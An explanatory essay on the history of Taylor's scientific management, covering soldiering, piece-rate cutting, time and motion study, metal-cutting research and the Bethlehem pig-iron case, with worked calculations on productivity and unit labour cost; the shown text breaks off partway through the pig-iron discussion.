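# Scientific management and what its history suggests about automation and labour productivity

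## What was scientific management, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Scientific management is a programme for running workplaces that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915) began in a Philadelphia steelworks in the early 1880s. Taylor and his followers measured how people did a job, split the job into small parts, chose the method they judged best, and set a standard time for it that included rest and unavoidable delay. Managers planned the work and workers followed the plan. The programme had no settled name until 1910. Europeans widely called it Taylorism, and the historian Daniel Nelson notes in *A Mental Revolution* (1992) that American social scientists took up the word after the Second World War.

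Employers bought labour without knowing how much work a person could do in a day, and workers had good reasons not to let them find out. Taylor offered the programme as the solution to this problem.

### The factory of about 1880

By the middle of the nineteenth century, American railroads had elaborate systems of internal reporting, but factories did not. Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*, describes the factory of the period as a loose cluster of operations that depended on the plant's executives and on personal relations between supervisors. Each foreman ran his own department almost independently. He organised the materials, directed the machines, recorded the costs, and hired and fired workers.

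Skilled workers below the foremen decided a great deal for themselves. Men who puddled iron, blew window glass or rolled steel had learned their trades on the job and knew far more about them than their employers did, as the labour historian David Montgomery explains in *The Past and Future of Workers' Control*. They also kept to a code that set a "stint", a level of output no decent member of the trade would exceed. A man who went over it was called a "hog" or a "job wrecker". The window-glass workers, who belonged to the Knights of Labor, a national labour body, had a written code that limited output to 48 boxes of glass a week, banned blowing between 15 June and 15 September, and required foremen to join the union. In 1884 their employers tried to break the 48-box limit. According to a labour newspaper that plainly sided with the workers, the men offered to take a pay cut averaging 10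 per cent if they could keep the limit, and they kept it.

Taylor described the ordinary factory in similar terms in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). A factory with 500 to 1,000 men might contain twenty or thirty trades, and the men in each trade might have fifty or a hundred ways of doing the same small task, because they had learned by watching whoever stood nearby. Good managers knew that the men's combined knowledge far exceeded their own, so they left the method to the men and tried to get goodwill and effort in return.

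Some firms went further and handed a whole class of work to an inside contractor, a workman who took it on at an agreed price and employed his own helpers. A contractor had a strong motive to find the quickest way to work. But Taylor observed that many contractors also held output down and refused improvements during a contract, since a large profit on one contract meant a lower price on the next.

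### Day pay, piece rates and soldiering

Under day pay, a worker earned the same whether he hurried or not. Employers who disliked the results turned to the piece rate, which is pay per unit produced. David Schloss, who studied English factories, often found that the change brought 30 to 50 per cent more work. *Scientific Management* (Drury, 1915), an early history of the movement by an Ohio State University economist, describes the trouble that followed. The employer guesses how long a job should take a skilled man and sets a rate that would pay him a normal day's wage. An ambitious worker then finds ways to go faster and earns, say, 30 per cent more than his fellows. Someone in the office sees the payroll, decides there has been a mistake, and cuts the rate. One employer boasted of cutting the rate five times on a single job.

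Suppose a machinist is paid 20 cents a piece and makes 10 pieces a day, and his employer thinks two dollars a day is about right for a man of his class.

| | Pieces a day | Rate per piece | Day's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 10 | 20 cents | $2.00 |
| Faster pace, before the cut | 15 | 20 cents | $3.00 |
| Faster pace, after the cut | 15 | 14 cents | $2.10 |
| Usual pace, after the cut | 10 | 14 cents | $1.40 |

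After the cut he makes 50 per cent more pieces for 5 per cent more money. If he returns to his old pace, he earns only $1.40 a day. The cut also lowers the pay of everyone else on the job, including men who never sped up. Suppose he would want an extra 50 cents a day to accept the faster pace. Compared with making ten pieces at the old rate, he is then 50 cents a day better off until the cut and 40 cents a day worse off afterwards. Unless he expects the cut to be a long way off, he should stay at ten pieces, and his workmates have good reason to make sure he does.

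Taylor called deliberately holding down output "soldiering". He attributed some of it to laziness but most of it to calculation. In *Shop Management* (1911, first published in 1903), he argued that practically every employer had a maximum daily wage in mind for each class of worker, that the workers soon discovered the figure, and that they avoided creating any record of how fast a job could be done. Under piece rates, the habit became so fixed that men would limit a machine's output even when producing more would have required no extra effort.

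Drury thought rate cutting had causes besides employers' greed. Employers almost always allow too much time when they price a new job, because the first trials are slow and clumsy. Workers then find faster methods, and if the rate stays the same, their pay can rise to several times the normal wage, while competitors with lower rates undercut the firm. So in his view, the usual way of setting piece rates led more or less automatically to rate cutting, which led to soldiering.

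Workers also went slow because they feared that higher output would put others in the trade out of work. Taylor called this a fallacy and pointed to shoemaking. Machinery had made shoes so cheap that working people bought one or two pairs a year instead of one pair every five years, and the industry employed relatively more people than before. The example is fair, but it depends on demand growing faster than output per worker, as it did for shoes, and that need not happen with every product.

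Taylor had seen soldiering first-hand. He joined the Midvale Steel Company as a labourer in 1878, then ran a lathe, and then became boss of the lathe gang. The men had agreed on a pace for every machine and told each newcomer what it was. Taylor estimated that it produced a third of a good day's work. To raise it, he sacked men, lowered wages, cut piece rates, and trained new hands who promised to work faster. The men broke machines and blamed him for running the machines too hard. After about three years, output had risen, and in many cases doubled. Yet when friends in the shop asked him whether producing more was in their interest, he told them that in their place he would fight it too.

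The figure of one third is somewhat doubtful. Taylor formed that opinion before he had studied the work systematically, and Nelson finds that Taylor interpreted his records and recollections liberally in his later writing. Taylor's account of the men's motives is easier to believe, because it was awkward for a manager to admit.

### The engineers' answer

Taylor was one of a group of engineers trying to bring order to the factory, in a movement historians call systematic management. *Systematic Management* (1961), a comparison of late nineteenth-century practice, connects the movement with the fact that the best technical people in American industry worked on production lines, while those in Europe worked on products. The reformers wanted to replace guesswork with cost accounts, production schedules and incentive wages, and to move power from the foreman to the plant manager. Their main forum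 was the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Henry Towne, a lock manufacturer, told its members in 1886 that running a factory was as much an engineer's job as designing a machine.

Much of the discussion was about wages. Towne's own scheme, started in 1887, divided any saving in a department's costs between the firm and its workers. Under a plan Frederick Halsey proposed in 1891, a worker kept his hourly wage and, if he beat the usual time for a job, received a premium of about a third of the wages saved. The employer kept the rest, so he was less tempted to cut the rate later.

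Taylor admired the Halsey plan but thought its "usual time" was unreliable, because it was whatever the men had let the employer see. The plan therefore paid most to the workers who had deceived the employer most. He imagined two workers, Smart and Honest, who earn 20 cents an hour and have similar jobs that each need one hour. At first, Smart stretches his job to four hours, while Honest takes an hour and a half. Once both finish in one hour, Smart collects 40 cents for the job and Honest about 23.

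His alternative, which he presented to the society in 1895, was to find out independently how long the work ought to take. He had an observer time each element of a job with a stopwatch (time study) and based the rate on the total. He reasoned that if the rate was right from the beginning, the employer would never need to cut it and the worker would have no reason to hide how fast he could work. But while measurement could correct an employer's mistake about the time, he could still cut the rate, and many workers suspected that time study would become a pretext for doing so.

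### How the programme got its name

Taylor rose to chief engineer at Midvale, then left and spent a few unhappy years running a paper-making company in Maine before becoming a self-employed consultant in 1893. From 1898 to 1901 he worked for the Bethlehem steel company in Pennsylvania, where he introduced all of his methods together and helped to discover high-speed steel, an alloy that greatly improved metal-cutting tools. Nelson dates scientific management proper from these years. Taylor combined the separate measures of systematic management into one system and added time study. He quarrelled with Bethlehem's managers, left, and spent the rest of his life promoting the system, beginning with *Shop Management* in 1903.

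Few people outside engineering had noticed Taylor's methods until the railroads of the north-eastern United States asked to raise their freight charges in 1910. The railroads argued before the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, that higher wages had driven up their costs. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer for the shippers, replied that better management would let them pay high wages and still reduce costs. In October he met several of Taylor's associates in the apartment of one of them, Henry Gantt, to choose a name for this kind of management. They considered "Taylor System", "Functional Management", "Shop Management" and "Efficiency", and settled on "scientific management". At the hearings in November, Brandeis's witnesses testified that it had at least doubled or tripled output per worker, and the consultant Harrington Emerson estimated that the railroads could save a million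 dollars a day.

The commission refused the increase, mainly because the railroads were already earning enough. It considered scientific management experimental and gave it two short paragraphs in a 64-page report. The press took far more interest. Drury counted 15 periodical articles on efficiency in 1910 and 59 in 1911, the year Taylor published *The Principles of Scientific Management* for general readers.

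### The four principles and the promise

The book lists four new duties for managers:

1. They develop a science for each element of a man's work, to replace rule of thumb.
2. They select workers scientifically and then train them, where previously a worker chose his own work and trained himself as best he could.
3. They cooperate with the workers to make sure that the work follows the science.
4. They take over the part of the work for which they are better fitted than the workers, so that the two sides share work and responsibility almost equally.

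The last of these was the largest change, because managers took over the planning. Each worker was to receive a fixed amount of work for the day, usually in writing, with the method and time limit laid down. Taylor called this a "task", but "daily task" is clearer, because economists use "task" for one identifiable unit of work within a job, such as clamping a casting to a machine. "Almost equally" overstates the workers' share in this arrangement. Taylor had been blunter in *Shop Management*, where he wrote that control of speed "rests entirely with the management".

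In exchange he promised high wages together with a low labour cost. A worker who completed the daily task would earn 30 to 100 per cent more than usual, and the employer would still pay less for each unit. Two definitions show when this is possible. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labour productivity as real output per hour worked, and its handbook on *Industry Productivity Measures* defines unit labour cost as labour compensation per unit of output:

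labour productivity = output ÷ hours of labour

unit labour cost = labour compensation ÷ output = hourly compensation ÷ labour productivity

Unit labour cost therefore falls whenever productivity grows by a larger proportion than hourly pay. Taylor claimed that output per man had doubled on average in the firms that used his system. If output per hour doubles and pay rises by 60 per cent, unit labour cost falls by 20 per cent (1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8). At the top of his range, where pay also doubles, unit labour cost stays the same, so output would have to more than double to fulfil the promise.

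Measured productivity also depends on whose hours are counted. Taylor usually gave output per workman. The Bureau counts the hours of everyone who works in the business, which would include the clerks and planners his system added. Suppose ten men double their output and the firm hires two planners to make this possible. Output per workman rises by 100 per cent, but output per person rises by only 67 per cent.

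### Reorganising, mechanising and automating

The Bureau lists better management among the reasons output per hour can rise, along with new technology, more skilled workers, larger scale and more capital. You can't tell from a productivity figure alone which of these caused an increase. In the history of scientific management, it is important to distinguish three changes that often happened together.

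An employer can reorganise the work of a man who planes iron castings so that the casting and the right clamps are ready when he needs them and he follows a set order of steps, using the same planer as before. The employer can also mechanise part of the work, for instance with a powered hoist that the man operates to lift castings he used to lift by hand. Or the employer can automate the work with equipment that loads, planes and unloads the casting, so that no worker does any of these tasks.

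In his foreword to *Shop Management*, Towne distinguished Taylor's work from mechanisation. He wrote that replacing unaided human labour with machinery had been the great industrial achievement of the nineteenth century, and that Taylor was now raising the efficiency of labour itself. In practice the two overlapped. Taylor conceded that in most of his complicated cases the increase in output came partly from changes to machines and tools, but he still credited those gains to his system because a time study nearly always showed that the changes were necessary.

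Taylor's argument has little to do with automation, but there is an obvious connection. Once an engineer has written a job down as a series of small steps, each with a fixed method, a machine builder or programmer has something to copy. If firms usually automated jobs after breaking them down this way, then the jobs they are measuring and splitting up now are probably the ones they will automate next, and the experience of Taylor's workers may help us predict who will benefit. But the history of scientific management may be a poor guide to automation today. The gains may have been smaller than Taylor claimed, or may have come mostly from better machines. Firms may have automated many jobs that nobody had ever timed. And a system that learns from examples may not need anyone to write the steps down.

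## How did an engineer break a job down and set a standard?

### Five steps

Near the end of *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor gave a recipe for studying a simple manual job. In most trades, he thought, an ordinary person could follow it with a stopwatch and a ruled notebook:

1. Find 10 or 15 men who are especially skilful at the job, preferably in as many different firms and parts of the country.
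2. Study the exact series of elementary motions that each man makes, and the tools he uses.
3. Time each motion with a stopwatch, and pick the quickest way of doing each part of the work.
4. Cut out all false, slow and useless movements.
5. Join the quickest and best movements into one series, together with the best tools.

Instructors learned the new method and taught it to every worker in the firm. It stayed in force until somebody found a quicker one.

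Suppose an observer times three machinists as they prepare a casting for the lathe (the names and figures are invented).

| Seconds | Lift the casting | Clamp it | Set the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| Brown | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Clark | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Quickest of each | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |

The combined method takes 15 seconds, a sixth less than Clark needs, although nobody has ever done the job that fast. If knowledge of a trade is scattered among men who have never watched each other, an outsider who compares them can find a method none of them knew.

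But the sum is only right if the parts don't affect each other. Perhaps Clark sets his tool so quickly because he takes more care over the clamping, in which case nobody can match both his 4 seconds and Brown's 6. And if the observer relies on a few readings, some of the quickest times will be lucky ones. As a safeguard, Taylor wanted a new observer to add up one or two sets of times early on and test the total, either by comparing it with the time for a job that he knew a man had done fast or by setting a time that a workman would have to meet.

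### Timing the work

Taylor started timing the elements of jobs in 1883, when he was foreman of the machine shop at Midvale. An element is usually a small part of a task, such as throwing one shovelful when loading a barrow. Until then, the usual way to set a time had been to search the records of similar jobs and guess.

*Shop Management* includes a worked example on digging earth with a wheelbarrow, which Taylor took from the engineer Sanford Thompson, who was timing the building trades for him. Thompson's form listed filling the barrow, getting ready to wheel it, wheeling it full for 100 feet, dumping and turning, returning empty for 100 feet, and dropping the barrow to start shovelling again. The time for one load, before any rest, is then:

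time per load = fill + start + dump + drop + (distance ÷ 100) × (wheel full + return empty)

Thompson also timed the whole job, including pauses. He compared this total with the sum of the times for each element, and estimated rest and unavoidable delay at about 27 per cent.

An engineer who timed small elements of a job could reuse those times for other jobs. To switch from sand to clay, Thompson only had to time the filling again. Taylor estimated that with the times for fifty or sixty elements, an engineer could set the time for many thousands of shovelling jobs, including jobs no one had yet timed.

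Some elements were too short to time singly with a stopwatch. A labourer loading pig iron (heavy bars of crude iron) picks up a bar, walks to the wagon, puts the bar down and walks back. Picking up and putting down take only a moment, so Taylor timed three successive elements together and worked out the single ones by algebra. If the four possible runs of three take 11, 16, 10 and 17 seconds, they add up to 54 seconds. Each element appears in three of the runs, so the full cycle takes 54 ÷ 3 = 18 seconds. The run without picking up takes 16 seconds, so picking up takes 2. Taylor was puzzled that this method sometimes failed. His mathematician, Carl Barth, worked out that the number of elements in a run must share no factor other than 1 with the number in the cycle. With runs of two in a cycle of four, for example, one equation follows from the other three, so there is no single solution.

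The work was slow. Thompson spent six years on eight building trades, and the tables and text for one of them filled about 250 pages. Taylor and his first assistant had to throw away months of observations because they had not written down some detail that seemed unimportant at the time, such as the length of a bolt or the style of a clamp.

Thompson also designed a leather case that looked like a pocket notebook and hid up to three stopwatches, which he could operate with his fingers without the workman noticing. Taylor said he did not believe in spying on workers, and that it was generally best to tell a man he was being timed if the result would affect him. But he recommended the case for jobs where telling the man "would only result in a row".

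Since no two men work at the same speed, Taylor preferred to time only "first-class" men working at their best, and sometimes paid them extra for it. He then estimated how far an average man would fall short. He nearly always set the daily task at a level that demanded a first-class man's best effort, though he set it somewhat lower in a country town than in a city with plenty of good workers, such as Philadelphia. One sample instruction card gave 65 minutes as the proper time for a job but allowed 108 minutes, two-thirds more, for a man to earn his bonus the first time he did it. The stopwatch measured how long a particular man took, but management decided the standard, based partly on how easily the firm could replace its workers.

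### Standard time and the pace rating

Later industrial engineers no longer needed to find a first-class man. They time a trained worker at whatever pace he happens to be working, judge how that compares with a normal pace, and correct for the difference:

standard time = observed time × pace rating × allowance

Suppose a worker takes 0.50 minutes on average to drill a part. The observer judges that he is working 10 per cent faster than normal, which makes the pace rating 1.10. The firm adds 15 per cent for rest, personal needs and unavoidable delay, so the standard time is:

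0.50 × 1.10 × 1.15 = 0.6325 minutes

At this rate a worker makes about 95 pieces an hour (60 ÷ 0.6325). Other ratings of the same man lead to quite different standards:

| Pace rating | Standard time (minutes) | Pieces an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5175 | 116 |
| 1.00 | 0.5750 | 104 |
| 1.10 | 0.6325 | 95 |
| 1.20 | 0.6900 | 87 |

The stopwatch reading is 0.50 minutes in every row. An observer who thinks the worker is dawdling will ask for a third more pieces than one who thinks he is rushing. A worker who makes 95 pieces an hour meets the standard exactly if the observer rated him at 1.10, but falls 9 per cent short at a rating of 1.00.

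Employers can reduce the disagreement by training observers on a shared reference. One British scale puts standard pace at 100, illustrated by a brisk walk, and rates a steady walk at 75. But training can't settle what pace an employer is entitled to expect or how much rest a worker should be allowed. The worker also has a reason to mislead the observer with a new form of soldiering, since he will get a generous time if he can work slowly while looking busy.

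The rating matters less when a machine sets the pace. If an automatic feed accounts for half of the 0.50 minutes, the observer rates only the other half. Ratings from 0.90 to 1.20 then give between 110 and 95 pieces an hour, instead of between 116 and 87. For the machine's half, an engineer needs to know how fast the machine ought to run, a question that took Taylor much longer than any time study.

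### Twenty-six years of cutting metal

A machinist has to choose a cutting speed (how fast the metal moves past the tool) and a feed (how far the tool advances with each turn or stroke). Cutting too slowly wastes time, while cutting too fast soon wears out the tool's edge through heat and friction. Machinists chose both speed and feed by experience.

Taylor got permission from the president of Midvale to run some experiments, which began in 1880 according to one of his books and 1881 according to the other. He expected to finish in six months. By then he had learned enough to repay the cost several times over, but he had also found that he knew only a small fraction of what he needed to know. The experiments continued, with interruptions, for about 26 years. According to Taylor, he and his colleagues fitted up ten machines, recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, cut more than 800,000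 pounds of steel and iron into chips, and spent between $150,000 and $200,000.

They found that twelve variables affected the best cutting speed. Taylor gave the size of the effect for nine of them:

| Variable | Slowest to fastest cutting speed |
|---|---|
| Hardness of the metal being cut | 1 to 100 |
| Steel in the tool, and its heat treatment | 1 to 7 |
| Shape of the cutting edge | 1 to 6 |
| Thickness of the shaving | 1 to 3.5 |
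| Dry tool, or one cooled by a heavy stream of water | 1 to 1.41 |
| Depth of the cut | 1 to 1.36 |
| Regrinding the tool every 90 minutes, or every 20 | 1 to 1.20 |
| Chattering tool, or one running smoothly | 1 to 1.15 |
| Angles of the tool | 1 to 1.023 |

The other three variables were the diameter of the piece, the pressure of the chip on the tool, and the power and available speeds of the machine. Taylor originally set out to find the best angles and shapes for tools. The shape mattered a great deal, but the angles, over the range he quoted, changed the speed by about 2 per cent. Each experiment took a long time because he had to hold eleven variables steady while he changed the twelfth. He found keeping them steady much harder than taking the measurements.

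He and his colleagues then fitted formulas to the results. The simplest links the cutting speed V, in feet per minute, to the number of minutes T that the tool lasts before it needs regrinding, with everything else fixed:

V = 90 ÷ T^(1/8)

For a tool that lasts 20 minutes, T^(1/8) is about 1.454, so V is about 62 feet a minute. For one that lasts 90 minutes, T^(1/8) is about 1.755 and V is about 51. The first tool can therefore cut about 1.21 times as fast as the second, which agrees with the 1.20 in Taylor's list.

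The eighth root makes tool life very sensitive to speed. A machinist who runs his lathe 10 per cent faster cuts the life of the tool by more than half, because 1.1 to the eighth power is about 2.14. A man who had ruined a few tools would understandably settle on a cautious speed.

With the formula, an engineer can work out how cautious to be. Suppose it takes three minutes to change a worn tool. Over a whole cycle of cutting and changing, the average speed is V × T ÷ (T + 3), and a little calculus shows that this is highest when T is seven times the changing time, or 21 minutes. The lathe then averages about 54 feet a minute with the stops included. A tool that lasts 90 minutes averages about 50, because it cuts slowly, and a tool that lasts 5 minutes averages about 46, because the man is always changing it. (The sum leaves out the cost of the tools and of grinding them, which would favour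 a somewhat slower speed.)

Taylor estimated that a good mathematician working with all twelve variables would need two to six hours to find the right speed and feed for one job, which was longer than most jobs took. He offered fees to well-known mathematicians for a quicker method, and they told him that such a problem could only be solved by trial and error. His own staff worked on the problem intermittently for fifteen years. One colleague drew sets of curves that he could lay over each other. Henry Gantt spent about a year and a half on an improvement. In 1900, at Bethlehem, Barth made a slide rule that solved the problem in less than half a minute.

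A slide rule has sliding scales on which distances represent logarithms. Adding two distances multiplies the numbers they represent, and dividing a distance by eight gives an eighth root, so the slide rule suits formulas built from products and powers. Barth's system used a separate rule for each machine or class of machines. A mechanic with no mathematics could set the scales for his job and read off the speed and feed, instead of having to judge the speed himself.

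The same research led to high-speed steel. Bethlehem's tools were made of many kinds of steel, and Taylor and the metallurgist Maunsel White were testing them to choose a standard. Metalworkers had known for years that too much heat ruined a tool, and they called such steel "burnt". According to ASM International, a society of materials engineers, Taylor and White heated tools to between 2,200 and 2,400 degrees Fahrenheit, almost the melting point, and found that those made of tungsten steel became far better. The society says later researchers explained that dissolving the tungsten in the steel requires this much heat. Taylor gave an example in which the new steel cut at 60 feet a minute and the best carbon steel, under the same conditions, at 12.

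Taylor published the metal-cutting results in 1906 in a 248-page paper with 24 folding inserts. Henry Towne called it a masterpiece in his foreword to Taylor's *Shop Management*. Engineers went on using it. Digges reported US government tests that still compared steels by their "Taylor speeds" in *The Influence of Chemical Composition and Heat Treatment of Steel Forgings*.

To show the value of the research, Taylor described a visit to a firm of about 300 men that had made the same machine for ten to fifteen years. The superintendent did not believe that anyone could double his output, so he chose a typical lathe for a test. Its operator had worked on the same few parts for over a decade. Taylor's men recorded how long the operator took to make each part, analysed the lathe with slide rules, and changed its pulleys so that it ran at suitable speeds. They also reshaped and treated the tools,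 using the same high-speed steel as the shop already did. They then finished the parts two and a half to nine times as fast.

Taylor concluded that no machinist could find the best method alone. He had good grounds for this in metal cutting, where a man on piece rates couldn't spend months holding eleven variables steady and usually had no say over the pulleys. But Taylor admitted that metal cutting was almost an extreme case and that the "science" of most trades was far simpler. In a time study of shovelling, the engineer took the best method from skilled workers, while in metal cutting the engineer discovered things that no worker had known.

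### Gilbreth's bricklayers

The building contractor Frank Gilbreth (1868–1924) cared more about how a man moved than how long he took. He had studied bricklaying in his youth, and he examined each motion in the job.

A bricklayer usually bent down to his feet for each brick and each trowel of mortar, about a thousand times a day. Gilbreth put the bricks and mortar on an adjustable scaffold, which a labourer raised as the wall grew. He worked out where the bricklayer should stand to reach the pile without taking a step. Another labourer sorted the bricks beforehand and set them on a wooden frame with the best edge up, so the bricklayer no longer turned each one over to inspect it. Gilbreth had the mortar mixed so that a man could press a brick into place by hand without tapping it with his trowel. He also taught the men to pick up a brick with the left hand while taking mortar with the right.

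In Taylor's account, these changes reduced the motions per brick from eighteen to five. Gilbreth reported that his union bricklayers averaged 350 bricks an hour each on a 12-inch-thick wall in one large building, compared with 120 under the old methods in the same district.

The figures come from Gilbreth himself, who had a system to sell, and they describe selected workmen who had already become skilful at the new method. He dropped those who did not learn it. The figure of 350 is output per bricklayer, and the new method gave the labourers extra work. If each pair of bricklayers had shared one helper before and each man needed his own afterwards, output per person would have more than doubled, from 80 bricks an hour (120 ÷ 1.5) to 175 (350 ÷ 2), rather than nearly tripled. The new method needed little new equipment, and many of the changes look like improvements that any bricklayer would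 have welcomed.

Taylor asked why bricklayers hadn't made the changes themselves over thousands of years, and he attributed this mostly to how the work was organised rather than to their intelligence. All the walls of a building have to rise together, so a bricklayer can't work much faster than the man beside him. He also can't order the labourers to sort his bricks. Taylor inferred that management had to enforce the new methods and pace. His argument shows that somebody had to coordinate the changes, but not that the workers could have no part in deciding them.

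### Motion study against time study

Taylor at first treated Gilbreth's motion study as a fine example of his own work, but it had a different purpose from time study. Engineers timed a job with a stopwatch to find how long it should take, usually so they could set a piece rate or a daily task. Gilbreth wanted to know which movements the job needed at all. He argued that a worker who wasted fewer movements could produce more without hurrying, and he hoped unions would find this easier to accept.

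In 1912 Gilbreth began to film workers at the New England Butt Company, a maker of braiding machines in Rhode Island. He placed a clock in the picture and a grid behind the worker, so he could time each movement to a thousandth of a second. For another client, a handkerchief manufacturer, he fixed a small lamp to a worker's finger and photographed it with a long exposure. The light traced the hand's path as a bright line, and he changed the tools and movements until the line was short and smooth. By 1915 he had divided all manual work into sixteen basic motions, among them "search", "grasp", "assemble" and "wait". He called them therbligs, roughly his own name backwards, and charted what each part of the body was doing at every moment. If one hand only held an object while the other worked, he redesigned the job so that both could work.

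Gilbreth told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that filming had revolutionised assembly at the Butt Company and had raised output from 11 or 12 machines a day per assembler to 60. But the historian Brian Price, in a chapter of Nelson's *A Mental Revolution*, found from Gilbreth's papers that Gilbreth had done most of the work by ordinary observation before his film laboratory was ready. Output per assembler rose so much because he had handed the slow parts of the job to other workers. Since he couldn't light the factory well enough for filming, he still used a stopwatch to set nearly all the piece rates. This is reason to be somewhat suspicious of the bricklaying figures too.

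Taylor had already grown wary of Gilbreth after bricklayers struck successfully on two of Gilbreth's sites, in 1908 and 1911. The two men fell out in 1914, while Gilbreth was working for a company in Berlin. The owners of the handkerchief firm complained to Taylor about Gilbreth's work, and Taylor arranged for one of his own followers to finish it. Gilbreth saw this as an open attack. He and his wife Lillian, a psychologist and his business partner, began to present motion study as the humane and truly scientific alternative to the stopwatch.

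In December 1920 they argued to Taylor's followers that a stopwatch reading depends on when the observer presses the button, and that only film could establish "the one best way" to do a job. Price describes a surprisingly mild response. One time-study expert admitted that he had often wanted something more accurate than a stopwatch for detailed work. Barth replied that people still used magnifying glasses after the invention of the microscope.

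The British psychologist Charles Myers made a more serious objection. He wrote that workers differ in body and mind, so "there is no One Best Way". The Gilbreths conceded that they had never seen two workers make exactly the same motions, but they wanted everyone to learn the standard method first and depart from it only with the engineer's approval. Myers had the stronger argument. The bricklaying suggests that a good standard method may well beat the average of fifty improvised ones, but that doesn't make it the best for each person.

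A camera recorded what a worker did more exactly than a stopwatch could, but an employer setting a standard still had to judge whether the worker's pace was reasonable. Engineers later used large numbers of films to compile tables of times for basic motions. They set the normal pace once, when they made the tables, and could then calculate a standard for a job without timing anyone.

In practice the quarrel faded. Cheaper cameras went on sale in 1923, and Frank died the next year. Lillian ran courses for engineers from large companies, and in 1928 she told Taylor's followers that time study and motion study were "fundamentally complementary". Textbooks began to combine the two, with the engineer improving the method first and timing it afterwards.

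### The planning office

A worker cannot follow a standard method if the right tool is missing or the next casting has not arrived, and a standard time holds only if conditions stay the same. Taylor therefore standardised tools, belts and machine care before he set daily tasks. He said that a shop with uniformly second-rate tools would do better than one with mostly first-rate tools and a few bad ones, because the men would adopt the pace that suited the worst tools.

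All this required planning, and Taylor wanted to move "all possible brain work" out of the shop and into a planning office nearby. The office analysed each order, chose the sequence of machines for each part, tracked materials and the work waiting at each machine, set times, and calculated costs. At Bethlehem one such office ran a machine shop more than a quarter of a mile long. Taylor said that, in theory, the works should run smoothly even if the managers went away for a month.

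The office sent its orders to the shop on instruction cards. A card for lathe work listed the drawing and tools to use, the starting point and depth of each cut, the number of cuts, the speed and feed, the time allowed for each operation, and the pay for finishing on time. Several specialists could contribute to one card. One chose the speeds with a slide rule, another worked out how to set up the piece, and a third took the times from the time-study records.

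Writing an instruction card could take a lot of work. At Midvale, Taylor asked an assistant to write one for cleaning and overhauling the boilers. The assistant failed, so Taylor cleaned and overhauled a set of boilers himself and timed each part of the work. He found that much of the time was wasted because the worker was in cramped positions. He had thick pads made for the elbows, knees and hips, designed special tools, and numbered each tool so that the full set could go out in one box. The finished card ran to several typed pages.

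Taylor thought workers would ignore written instructions if no one explained and enforced them. He also thought that the traditional foreman had an impossible job, since it called for a machinist, planner, clerk, teacher and judge in one person. He therefore divided it among eight "functional" foremen, each with authority over every worker in his own speciality:

| Foreman | Place | Duty |
|---|---|---|
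| Route clerk | Planning office | Decides the path and order of the work |
| Instruction card clerk | Planning office | Issues the cards and sorts out difficulties with them |
| Time and cost clerk | Planning office | Collects records of time and cost |
| Disciplinarian | Planning office | Deals with lateness, disobedience and poor work |
| Gang boss | Shop | Has the next job ready and shows how to set it up |
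| Speed boss | Shop | Sees that the man uses the right tools, speeds and feeds |
| Inspector | Shop | Checks quality |
| Repair boss | Shop | Sees that the man looks after his machine |

Taylor said he could train such a specialist in six to eighteen months, while an old-style boss took years and even then did only part of his job well. The drawback was that each worker had eight bosses. The speed boss took over from the gang boss once the piece was in the machine, and Taylor expected friction between them at that point. In a large shop each type of foreman needed a chief to settle disputes, and if two chiefs disagreed, the assistant superintendent decided. Most managers believed that a man should have only one boss. Taylor had used five of the eight roles at Midvale in 1882 and 1883, but it was years before he dared to recommend the principle to his superiors there.

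The office needed to know what had happened each day to plan the next, so each worker filled in a card when he finished a job and again at the end of the day. Taylor put the record of the worker's hours or piecework on the same card, and the office didn't enter his pay until he had completed the rest. Under what Taylor called the "exception principle", managers received short summaries that compared results with past averages and pointed out only the unusually good and bad ones.

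Many employers regarded clerks and planners as "non-producers" and tried to have as few as possible. Taylor replied that most of the planning was existing work that had been moved, because someone in the shop had always had to decide what to do next. By his own account, the main new task was the study of element times. He also compared three large and successful engineering companies in France, Germany and the United States, and found about one non-producer for every six or seven producers. A badly managed competitor had one for every eleven. Four companies are too few to prove that planners cause success, and Taylor did not claim that the three successful ones used his system. His count of non-producers also included salesmen, watchmen and messenger boys.

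The comparison helps to estimate the cost of the extra staff. A works with 77 producers has 7 non-producers at one for every eleven, and 11 at one for every seven. Moving from the first ratio to the second raises its total staff from 84 to 88, so each producer has to make just under 5 per cent more to keep output per person the same. The cost could be higher, because planners may earn more than labourers and Taylor's full system could easily need more than four extra people. Even so, if output per worker came close to doubling, the planning office would pay for itself many times over.

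## Did the methods raise output as much as was claimed?

Taylor's promise of high wages and low labour costs depended on very large increases in output per worker. The two cases he described most fully come from the yard of the Bethlehem steelworks, where labourers loaded pig iron and shovelled ore, coal and ash. He chose them because the work was so crude that, he argued, if measurement helped there, it would help anywhere. His claims are also easier to check in these cases, because the men used almost no machinery and Taylor published enough figures for a reader to redo his calculations.

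### The pig-iron story

In Taylor's account, some 80,000 tons of pig iron lay in a field beside the works until the Spanish-American War of 1898 pushed up the price and the company sold it. A gang of about 75 men loaded the iron into railway cars. Each man carried a bar, or "pig", weighing about 92 pounds up a sloping plank and dropped it in the car. The men averaged 12.5 long tons (of 2,240 pounds) each a day and earned $1.15. Taylor's staff calculated that a first-class man ought to load 47 or 48 long tons a day.

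Taylor and his staff watched the gang loading iron for three or four days, picked out four men who looked strong enough, and asked about their habits and ambitions. They chose a small man of Pennsylvania German descent, whom Taylor called Schmidt, who trotted home after work and was building a house in his spare time. For $1.85 a day, Schmidt agreed to do exactly as he was told, and a man with a watch told him when to carry and when to sit down. By half past five he had loaded 47.5 tons. Taylor wrote that Schmidt practically never fell short over the next three years, and that the staff trained other men one at a time until they were loading all the iron at this rate.

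The timed rests were supposed to be the scientific part. Taylor had paid for three rounds of experiments on heavy labour and had found no steady relation between the mechanical work a man did and how tired he became. Barth then plotted the results and decided that tiredness depended on the share of the day a man spent under load. A first-class man carrying 92-pound pigs of iron could be under load for 42 or 43 per cent of the day (Taylor gave both figures). With 46-pound half-pigs, he could be under load for 58 per cent. Taylor thought Schmidt would have worn himself out before noon if he had been left to decide when to rest.

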